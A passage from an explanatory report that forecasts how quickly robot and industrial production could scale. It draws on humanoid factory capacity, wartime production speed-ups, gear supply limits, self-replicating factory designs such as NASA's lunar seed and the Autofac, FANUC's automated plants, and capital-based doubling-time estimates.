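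IFR (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, over seven times the number of humanoids made that year. But demand for established kinds of robot grows more slowly than demand for new ones. The IFR forecasts 806,000 arm installations in 2029, which implies a doubling time of about nine years.

### Factories that can build more than they sell

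Humanoid makers are building factories for a market many times larger than today's. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Tesla gave no production figure for its Optimus humanoid at its July earnings call. Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

In October Musk said that "early production" had begun in Fremont, California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a line that can build a million robots a year, which matches its goal of 20,000 a week. Musk expects to reach that rate in "a year, maybe longer", and to ship the first robots to customers in 2027. Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, according to a count by the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). Even if Tesla now builds 5,000 a year, it would have to double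 output about every seven weeks to reach its target rate within a year.

UBTECH opened its plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September. The company says the plant has a capacity of 10,000 humanoids and can finish one every ten minutes (曹, 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*). At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. Running day and night for a year, the line would make over 50,000.

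Whether UBTECH's factory can keep up its pace depends partly on quality. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) describes robots with more than 2,000 screws each, in over 50 sizes, and an automatic system that controls and records how each screw is tightened. If the system tightened 99.9% of them correctly, the average robot would still have about two bad screws. UBTECH tests every finished robot for more than four hours.

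Sales lag well behind this capacity. UBTECH could make over 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025, but it delivered only about 1,000 in the first half of 2026. To meet its raised forecast of 5,000 Walker S robots for the year, it would have to ship at least four times as many in the second half as in the first. Leju Robotics shipped 650 humanoids in the first half, by Counterpoint's count, although the factory it built with a partner in Foshan can make over 10,000 a year, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, judges that the next test is whether robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to make production on this scale worthwhile.

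If robots suddenly became much more capable, companies could use this spare capacity to fill the first orders while they built new production lines.

### How war and other shocks have sped up production

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast output could grow after such a leap. They imagine robots that can do most manual tasks at a fraction of a worker's cost, so demand is almost unlimited and funding is not a constraint. They compare how fast production of other complex goods grew before and after a sudden jump in demand. A growth factor of 2 in the table means output doubled every year.

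| Case | Yearly growth factor before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

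Denain and Rivière multiply each robot's current growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, the range in the most comparable cases. Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, a growth factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.1, or a doubling every five months. They put the doubling time at five to eight months, and at 10 to 16 months for established products such as arms and drones.

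The range excludes the largest speed-up, synthetic rubber, and the smallest, drones. Synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing, so it is a poor match for an existing industry, and the build-up still took four years of wartime urgency. Drones look like a better match for robots because they are also small electric machines. But the drone figure covers the whole world, and growth was probably much faster in Ukraine, where production began in small workshops without conventional factories and rose to over two million drones a year.

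For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the leap in ability comes at the end of 2027, and that by then the doubling time has slowed to nine months and output has reached about 200,000 a year. The 2026 figures fit this path well. Shipments of 50,000 in 2026 imply a rate of about 50,000 a year in the middle of that year, and two nine-month doublings bring that to 200,000 at the end of 2027. Three years of growth with wartime speed-ups would then raise output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

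The top of that range looks too high. It requires output to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, which is faster than any case in the table, including rubber. Multiplying an already fast growth factor by a speed-up taken from slower industries probably exaggerates what factories can do. But the potential reward would be much larger than in any of these cases, since billions of people do physical work. Denain and Rivière leave open whether the comparisons are too optimistic or too pessimistic. They point out that wartime governments could also order whole industries to switch products, as they did with car factories.

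### Building the factories

Historical growth rates don't show what would limit robot production, so Denain and Rivière also look at factories and parts. Most of the time needed for a new factory goes on installing precision equipment, getting the process to work and training staff, rather than on constructing the building. Tesla's plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think a new factory in China would take six to nine months if money were no constraint. Western companies, which usually need two years or more, could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

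Making ten million humanoids a year does not look like it would take a prohibitive number of factories. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 a year in RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot plant. Denain and Rivière count only 60% of that target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that a car factory makes. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

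UBTECH's plant provides a rough check. It covers about 150,000 square feet, so its planned density is 0.07 robots per square foot, and ten million robots would need 150 million square feet. These are planned densities, and RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the 20 plants and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second estimate may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer workers per robot, but it isn't clear how many fewer. Even 800,000 would be less than 1% of China's manufacturing workforce, so recruiting assembly workers would probably not hold back production for long.

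### The gears that cap output near 500,000

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The main exception is the precision reducer, the set of gears between a motor and a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40, depending on the design.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number that one humanoid needs. Their reference robot uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids. The robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 2 million of these a year, also enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Output of the third type, the compact strain wave reducer, would be enough for about a million.

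The same method gives a ceiling for every other part, and these ceilings show how much the supply of each part would have to grow to support ten million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
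| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a push | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the 2025 output and ten times the forecast for 2026, so the supply of reducers does not yet limit production. The real ceiling is lower, because this figure assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. An industrial arm typically has six joints with a reducer in each, so 600,000 new arms a year already use about 3.6 million reducers.

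More dexterous hands could lower the ceiling much further. The reference robot is fairly simple and its hands are not very dexterous, while Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand. If each actuator needed a strain wave reducer, a robot would use 100 for its hands and 12 elsewhere, and the world's 12 million reducers would be enough for only about 107,000 robots. Today's reducer makers also may not be able to supply finger-sized ones in such numbers.

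The scenario assumes simple hands, which is a weakness. A robot that can do most manual tasks may well need good hands, and if so, the arrival of such robots would both create the demand and lower the limit on production. Denain and Rivière answer that much of the early demand would probably come from warehouses and light manufacturing, which don't need full dexterity. They add that better software has often made up for simple hardware, citing Physical Intelligence's precise work with plain grippers. Their answer is reasonable for the first few million robots, but less so for robots that repair machinery or build factories.

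Reducer makers can expand much faster than chip makers. They work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting low profit margins. Denain and Rivière think output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and that it could grow 10 to 30 times after a jump in demand. Suppliers of other parts would also have to grow. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says that suppliers of many of the most critical and costly parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production.

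These ceilings also leave out politics. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* cites Musk's 2025 statement that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets were limiting Optimus production. Countries outside China would pay more to replace Chinese suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

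### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's estimates are lower than the wartime comparisons because factories take time to build and the supply of gears is limited. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. The table gives the yearly production rates that Denain and Rivière think the world could reach by then.

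| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lower figure for humanoids is based on reducer output roughly quadrupling, and the middle figure is based on it growing 10 to 20 times. Drone makers could increase production soonest because they don't need special factories.

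All of this depends on a leap in ability that may not come by 2027, or for many years after. Forecasters who don't assume such a leap expect fewer humanoids in 2030. IDC raised its forecast for that year from 510,000 in April 2026 to over 750,000 in September, and Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000. Even IDC's newer forecast is half the low end of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable.

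Even ten million humanoids a year would at first add modestly to the world's labour. If each worked 140 hours a week at a person's pace, a year's production could do the work of 35 million people on 40-hour weeks. Billions of people do physical work, so each year of production at that rate would add only 1 or 2% to the physical workforce.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole build-out, and this assumption matters most for an industrial explosion. They mostly leave out the help robots could give in making more robots, which they expect to become important only after the first few waves of production. They also leave out superintelligent AI directing the work. Their projection is therefore closer to an estimate of how quickly the loop of robots making robots could get started than of how fast it could run.

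At ten million humanoids a year, factories would make about 830,000 a month, more than the 800,000 workers that the RoboFab ratio implies for all the assembly plants. If the robots were as capable as the scenario assumes, one month's output could staff every plant. Human workers would still have to make the gears, motors and sensors, and the machines that produce those parts, until robots took over that work as well.

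## What an industry must contain to copy itself

Robots that made their own gears, motors and sensors would still need steel, chips, electricity and the machine tools that cut the gears. In a full industrial explosion, machines would have to make all of these too. The mathematician John von Neumann, who also devised a model of how fast an economy can grow, worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s.

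### Instructions that a machine both follows and copies

People had two reasons to doubt that a machine could copy itself. Machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, as a car plant does when it makes cars. A machine would also need a complete description of itself to work from. If that description were part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

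Von Neumann dealt with both problems in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His imaginary machine has a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller that runs the other two. The instructions describe these three parts but not themselves.

The controller starts the constructor, which follows the instructions and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, puts the duplicate instructions into the new machine and releases it. The instructions don't need to describe themselves, because the copier reproduces them without interpreting them. Without the copying step, the new machine would have no instructions and could not build a third, and without the construction step there would be no new machine.

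Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes. Biologists later found that cells do use their DNA in both ways (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). Ribosomes follow the genetic instructions to build proteins, while enzymes copy the DNA for the next cell.

The instructions can also describe something extra, such as a solar panel, in which case the machine makes a panel every time it copies itself. The machine can build things more complex than itself if someone gives it longer instructions. Von Neumann thought that machines below some minimum complexity could make only simpler ones, but he didn't say what that minimum is for a real factory.

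A modern factory's instructions are its design files and control software, which cost almost nothing to copy. The constructor is much harder to supply. Von Neumann informally described a machine in a "sea" of spare parts that it only had to pick up and join. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that copying becomes trivial if the parts are finished enough. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise complete robot could be said to copy itself. So the claim that a system copies itself means little without a list of what it has to be given.

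### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group in Santa Clara, California, tried to list what a factory on the Moon would need to copy itself. The group imagined landing a "seed" of 100 tons that would dig up lunar soil, extract materials from it and build more of itself. It chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly because equipment becomes less efficient below a certain size. For example, the smallest practical plant for extracting materials with acid weighed about a ton, and the design needed two.

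| Part of the seed | Mass in tons | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | Help robots find their position |
| Paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig, haul and level soil |
| Chemical plant | 15–76 | Extract metals and other materials |
| Parts workshop | 0.1–20 | Cast and cut parts |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6–7 | Put parts together and mend machines |
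| Central computer | 2.2 | Direct the factory |
| Solar roof | 22 | Supply electricity |
| Total | 63–146 | |

The ranges are wide because the group knew little about some of the equipment. Its estimates for the parts workshop, which would have to make the pieces of every other machine, differ by a factor of about 150. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and describe the design as a proof of principle.

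The copying time of one year is an assumption too. The group chose it first, then estimated the equipment and power a seed would need to make 100 tons of its own components in that time. This is a working year, which the group's growth table counts as two calendar years, probably because solar-powered machines would have to stop during the two-week lunar night. If each factory built its own copy, one seed would become 512 factories after ten working years, the first of which is spent unpacking. If all the factories worked together on each new one, there would be about 12,400, because every new factory could start helping sooner.

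Freitas and Gilbreath then ask whether the factory could supply itself with everything it needs, an ability they call closure. They divide the problem into matter, energy and information. For example, a factory that built all its own machines but took orders from people on Earth would lack closure in information. A factory that can make every kind of part must also make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

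Designers find the gaps by checking the parts one by one. Each missing part requires another machine, some of whose parts are also missing. If each part requires an average of *r* new parts, a factory that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with 1,000 / (1 − *r*), which is 2,000 parts if *r* is 0.5 and 100,000 if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the number of parts grows without limit.

The list of things an industry needs to copy itself is finite, because people and machines together already make every machine in use. But this shows only that a system as large as the world economy is big enough. Freitas and Gilbreath say the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

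The group also calculated that the robots could get more than 90% of the materials they needed by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of factory. Getting the last few percent would take 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry. A 100-ton copy of the second factory would need about 300,000 tons of soil. Factories on Earth can get rare elements from concentrated ores, so they would not have to process as much material. But a self-copying system still benefits from simple materials, even where other materials would work better.

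### What the last few percent costs

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a system could make 90–96% of what it needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", because the system needs only small amounts of them but can't work without them.

Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and makes 96% of its own mass. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes of imports, which sounds like very little. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, of which 1,023 are new, and together they have needed 4,092 tonnes. In general, if each copy needs *m* tonnes of imports, *n* doublings need

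*m* × (2ⁿ − 1)

tonnes. The last of the ten doublings takes about half the total, and twenty doublings would take more than 4 million tonnes. The suppliers therefore have to double their output as often as the factories double in number. If they could deliver only 400 tonnes a year, the owners could add only 100 factories a year, however many factories were ready to copy themselves. The growth would no longer be exponential.

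Measuring closure by weight can also make a factory look more independent than it is. Suppose the 96 tonnes that the factory makes for itself would cost $5 a kilogram to buy, while the 4 tonnes of electronics and precision parts it imports cost $1,000 a kilogram. The imports would cost $4 million and the rest would be worth $480,000, so the factory would make about 11% of itself by value.

The parts a self-copying factory doesn't make tend to be the hardest to make, because designers first leave out parts that are light enough to ship cheaply and would need the most extra machinery. Chips are the clearest case. A robot's chips weigh very little, but a 100-tonne factory can't contain a chip plant, which needs extremely pure materials, very clean air and machines that draw patterns far finer than any machine shop can cut.

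Making precision bearings requires machines that can grind steel balls round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and instruments accurate enough to check them. Many sensors present both problems, because they contain chips and must be calibrated against something more accurate.

### A machine shop in a shed

Some engineers hope to avoid these problems by making the self-copying system small and simple. One engineer has proposed the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre across that would weigh around 50 kilograms. It would contain robot arms and machine tools at about a fifth of normal size, which an AI system in a distant data centre would control over Wi-Fi. Its owner would feed in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would build a second one.

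The proposal builds on an old observation that a machinist with a good workshop can make every machine in it. Its copying time comes from four steps:

1. A machinist would take about a year to build a whole machine shop.
2. Machines a fifth of the size make parts a fifth of the size, so at the same cutting speed they finish in a fifth of the time.
3. Robots work around the clock, which makes them about four times faster than a person on normal hours.
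4. Robots are clumsier than machinists, which doubles the time.

The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. At that pace, one Autofac would become roughly a thousand in a year.

The one-year figure in the first step is the weakest. The engineer took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as a machinist's wages. This counts transport and profit as labour, which makes the estimate too long. But the price also reflects specialised factories that make motors and bearings with very little labour, and one machinist in a general workshop would need much more time to make them. A professional machinist agreed with the estimate, but that is only one opinion. Smaller machines cut metal faster, but they might not be faster at picking up tiny parts, clearing away metal shavings or working out why a tool has snapped.

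Critics also think the design underestimates imports. Only 2% of the Autofac's weight would be something other than steel or lubricant. The engineer took that share from what the whole American economy consumes, which doesn't show that a working machine could be built in those proportions. To keep the share so low, the Autofac would cut steel with hardened steel tools, as workshops did a century ago. Machinists now prefer carbide tools, which cut faster and last longer. Parts made with the older tools would cost more, and if the Autofac's products couldn't be sold at a profit, it would spread only as long as someone subsidized it.

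The engineer imagines a billion Autofacs after three years. Each would need about a kilogram of imported parts, for a total of a million tonnes of electronics, wire, grinding wheels and other supplies. Each would also use about three kilowatts of electricity, so together they would use nearly as much as the world's power stations now produce on average.

The plan therefore has to grow to include wind turbines and a steel mill, which the Autofacs would have to build. A steel mill has a minimum size because a small batch of molten steel cools too quickly. The engineer guesses that the smallest sensible mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

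### Why a network is more likely

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that individual robots will be able to copy themselves. They expect a large network of machines in many factories, where some machines make parts for the machines that make parts for others. This network could reproduce as a whole.

Industrial plants differ in size, which is a strong reason to expect industry to copy itself as a network of plants rather than as a single machine. A machine shop can fit in a shed, a steel mill needs thousands of customers, and a chip plant needs far more. A single self-copying machine would need a tiny version of each, and most of these would be very inefficient. In a network, each plant can be an efficient size. The network can also copy its plants at different times, adding ten machine shops this month and a steel mill next year, as long as the supply of everything eventually keeps up.

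A network can also begin with existing industry. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial country as a kind of growing, self-copying organism made up of people and machines. On this view, the world already has full closure if human work counts as part of the system. Engineers could replace the people in an existing industry job by job while it kept running, instead of designing a self-copying industry from nothing.

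Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots to be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for human workers. Later machines would have shapes better suited to their work. They also think the first robots might specialise in making more robots, since that would be the most valuable use for them.

The disadvantage of a network is that it has thousands of suppliers, and a shortage at one of them can stop the rest. A self-copying shed would have a list of imports short enough for one engineer to check.

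### Factories where robots already build robots

Robots have helped build other robots for more than 45 years. The Japanese company FANUC, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, opened a $38 million robot factory near Mount Fuji in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle report that the company planned to make $70 million worth of robots and other electronic equipment in the first year, with 100 people supervising. Within five years, it hoped to make $300 million worth a year with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the number an ordinary factory would need.

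In August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the factory was about to double its output to around 185 robots a month, and that at times only one person was on the factory floor. By 1987, FANUC's whole complex had more than 400 robots and slightly fewer production workers, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987). One person watched the night shift on a television screen. In the motor plant, 70 workers and 130 robots made 18,000 motors a month, about a tenth of the workforce a conventional plant needed.

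Much of this came from changing the products. FANUC's engineers cut the number of parts in one motor controller from 1,070 to 573 and removed all its cables. Robots could then assemble it in 6 minutes instead of 90. This supports Binder's argument that manufacturers can redesign work to suit machines, at least where one company controls both the product and the factory.

The robot factory may have done less well. Freitas and Merkle cite an account in which the first "unmanned" attempt lost money and eventually closed, and FANUC revived the idea in 1998. Assembly seems to have been the difficulty. Writing for FANUC in *An Innovative Automatic Assembly System*, Sakakibara (1996) says that assembly had always been far less automated than machining. His team built a two-armed robot that assembled small robots, using cameras and force sensors on its wrists to correct for parts that were slightly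 out of place.

FANUC's factories are now much larger and more automated. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant, opened in 2018, that cuts raw castings into robot parts and inspects them automatically. A conveyor then carries the parts to the robot factory next door. FANUC says that at a machining factory opened in 2024, machines also do some preparation that used to need people, such as changing the jaws that hold a part in a lathe and supplying cutting fluid. The International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot* puts the company's output at about 8,000 robots a month, over 40 times the 1983 figure.

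People still do some of the assembly. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, workers and robots together assemble heavy parts and the spindles that turn the cutting tools. Freitas and Merkle listed several other jobs that were still mostly manual in 2004, including running cables through a machine, mounting lenses and fitting sensors. People also maintained the machines, found faults and designed each automatic process. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) described touring a FANUC factory where the one worker in sight seemed to be cleaning or lubricating machines.

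New factories still create jobs. Power Transmission Engineering's *Fanuc America Announces $90 Million Investment for U.S. Robot Manufacturing* (2026) reports that a planned building in Michigan should add 225 jobs, some of them in engineering rather than production.

FANUC comes closer to closure than most manufacturers because it makes its own motors, controllers, plastic parts and many of its machine tools. But none of the factories it lists makes steel or chips. Its robots have built robots for decades without setting off runaway growth, partly because most of the cost and work lay elsewhere in the supply chain. Demand was also limited for robots that could only repeat programmed movements. The 1980s factories are therefore good evidence that machines can do most of the work inside a well-designed plant, but weak evidence about what would happen if general-purpose robots could do most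 of the work outside it.

### When could the supply chain run without people?

Human workers are the import that today's industry can least do without. Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient, and so no longer need them, decades sooner than Lee does. In their debate, they disagree partly about robot bodies and partly about what people in the supply chain know and how many of them there are.

#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

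Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the plants running again. Running a chip plant depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI systems that had read every textbook would lack this knowledge too.

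Cotra has two answers. Chip companies can't keep up with demand from AI developers, so developers have good reason to train AI systems on these jobs before anyone disappears. AI systems may also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the jobs badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first answer works well for chip plants, where the rewards are large, but less well for the many unglamorous suppliers further up the chain, as their interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work there. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad mixture of text. To train such robots, developers would need recordings of a similarly broad mixture of physical work.

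Lee's thought experiment also probably makes the problem harder than it would be in practice. In a gradual change, AI systems would work beside the experts for years, and the cameras that let AI direct human workers would record much of what those workers know. Tacit knowledge would matter most if people left suddenly or refused to share what they knew.

#### The length of the chain

Lee also argues that a modern economy has too many odd jobs in too many places for a small group of people in one place to do them all. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, cut timber and fix a machine at a mine in Chile. He expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of many jobs, with a person on the spot to do the rest.

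Cotra thinks that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee disagrees, and his guesses range from millions to hundreds of millions of helpers. He accepts that a weaker form of self-sufficiency, in which AI makes all the decisions and people follow its instructions through earpieces, could arrive a decade or more before the full version.

The chain wouldn't have to include every product in today's economy, which supports Cotra's position. AI systems that only had to maintain and expand themselves wouldn't need clothes, restaurants or most farms. But they would need almost everything that goes into chips, power stations and mining equipment, which is where many of the hardest parts are.

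Cotra also points to a route that avoids most of this chain, in which very capable AI systems could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells already make all their own parts from simple chemicals, so something very small can have almost complete closure. Lee thinks such machines are possible but might take decades to develop.

#### The signs each would watch for

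Lee would watch how many humanoids companies build, what they can do and, above all, what they cost to buy and repair. He treats humanoids as an early sign that industry could run without people, because companies that still needed people for the last few percent of the work would prefer cheaper specialised machines. If robotics advanced quickly while humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people remained essential. He says that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind even if they had poor hands, since factories could redesign their machines with bigger knobs.

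Humanoid shipments grew in 2026, which counts against his view on the simplest version of that test. But few of those robots went to factories, and the reported wear on Optimus's hands is the kind of repair problem he has in mind. A better test would count only humanoids that factories keep using after a trial and buy again.

Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and the rate at which factories make humanoids. She would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robot control stopped improving, but it kept improving in 2026. She would most like someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI, from mines to power plants, and count how many people it needs each year. She guesses it needs tens of millions today. If the true number were 30 million, automating 99% of the work would still leave 300,000 people. Getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99% of it, and the remaining people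 would probably be doing the jobs that are hardest to automate.

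## How the doubling time of an automated industry is calculated

If machines took over all of those jobs, industry could double in the time its machines, buildings and power stations take to produce as many again. Researchers have estimated this doubling time by comparing the value of factories with their annual output, by calculating how soon a robot would earn back its cost, and by tracing purchases between nearly 400 American industries. In each case, they assume present-day equipment and no human workers.

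### Capital divided by yearly value added

Davidson and Hadshar begin with a factory's value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials, parts and energy. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factories and machines, it produces its own equivalent in a year. If it adds only half a billion, it takes two years. So

doubling time = value of the capital / value added per year

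For US manufacturing in 2022 they use $5.4 trillion of capital and $2.6 trillion of value added, which gives about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar made two slips in writing this down. They print both figures in billions instead of trillions, and they print the formula inverted, which would give a doubling time of half a year. Their worked examples and their answer use the correct formula. Value added was $2.67 trillion in 2022 and $2.82 trillion in 2023, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 2022 figure gives a doubling time of 2.0 years.

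Building a complete second set of factories takes two years if none of the new machines starts work until the set is finished. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is built, growth compounds at a rate of 2.67 / 5.4, or 49% a year, and the doubling time is 0.69 times the two years, or about 1.4 years. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year to wear, and buildings 2 to 4%. If the average were 9%, growth would fall to 40% a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

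Actual industry grows far more slowly than this because only a small share of factories make equipment for other factories, and because new factories need workers.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate in both directions. They consider it a small problem that complex factories often take more than a year to build, because determined builders have finished very ambitious ones faster. Labour costs matter more. The calculation treats all value added as available for building new capital, but "very roughly half" of it now goes to workers. That is about right, since FRED's *Compensation of employees* puts manufacturing pay at $1.25 trillion in 2022, or 47% of value added. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, only $1.41 trillion would be left for new capital and the doubling time would rise to 3.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper, and think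 that running factories day and night would more than make up for their cost.

Adjusting for better management brings the estimated doubling time down to roughly a year or less. They reason that abundant AI labour, directing every machine and robot, could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Multiplying their earlier figures for better workers and better-run firms would give a factor of six, but they consider that too aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly. The adjustment is as doubtful as the figures behind it, and without it the estimate stays between about 1.4 and 2 years.

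The calculation also covers only manufacturing. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from industries that need capital of their own, and all American private businesses together hold about $27 trillion of equipment and buildings, five times what manufacturers hold. Many factories also make things like bread and medicine, and their value added can't be turned into machinery.

### How soon a robot earns back its cost

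For their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots fall from the sky tomorrow. The robots can do every physical task, and AI systems direct them as skilfully as the best human workers. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would do three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again by being more productive than the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. They take the cost of making a humanoid as $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000. The payback time is then

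$100,000 / $240,000 a year = 0.42 years, or five months

They think the robots would take longer than this to double, because the $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the factory. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. But if the robot population doubles every year, the factories have to double every year too, so one year's robots have to cover the whole cost of the new factories. This makes the factory cost per robot ten times higher, or five times higher if the doubling time is two years.

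How much this matters depends on what the factory's share is, which Davidson and Hadshar do not estimate. Suppose it is $20,000 of the $100,000. If *T* is the doubling time in years, the $20,000 becomes $20,000 × 10/*T*, and the robot has to earn the total in *T* years:

240,000 × *T* = 80,000 + 20,000 × 10/*T*

The solution is about 1.1 years. It would be about 10 months if the factory's share of the price were 10%, about 19 months if the share were half, and about two years if the factory made up the whole price.

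Building faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a five-month doubling time would require building one in weeks, about 50 times faster. They expect the extra cost of speed to be small at a doubling time of two years. These two costs raise their estimate of the doubling time to one to two years. They then halve it, because they assume that half the cost of a robot now pays for human mental work that AI would do, and arrive again at about a year or less. They trust this method less than the first.

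The paper's estimate is less definite than that figure suggests. According to the main text, the first doublings might take "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Binder calculates a payback time of only six weeks. He values the robot's work at almost the same amount, $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, or about $263,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the price, because he assumes that a mass-produced humanoid would cost $30,000. That is less than a third of UBTECH's 2025 price, so his figure depends on production at the scale of the car industry. It also depends on robots working as fast as people. A robot that works at half a person's pace, like UBTECH's Walker S2, would take 12 weeks to pay for itself at Binder's price, and 20 months at Davidson and Hadshar's price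 and wage.

The time robots take to pay for themselves is a poor guide to how fast they could be physically copied. The first robots would earn human wages, but wages for manual work would fall once robots were plentiful. Payback would then take longer, even though the robots took no longer to build. Binder uses his six-week figure to argue that robots would be a small part of the cost of an automated economy. He doesn't use it as a doubling time.

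The researcher Carl Shulman took similar steps on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, and he also separated the financial return from the physical one. He started with a $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. He then raised the capital cost tenfold, for the same reason as Davidson and Hadshar. He thought that larger factories, better designs and no longer paying for human brainwork could together cut costs tenfold, cancelling the increase. This left a doubling time of less than a year, later falling to months. His estimate is the shortest of the group mainly because he allowed for large improvements in how robots are made, and nobody can yet check whether those improvements would come in time for the first doublings.

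### Tracing purchases through the whole economy

Neither calculation shows whether the suppliers of steel, electricity and machine tools would keep up with the robot factories. Binder therefore uses input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

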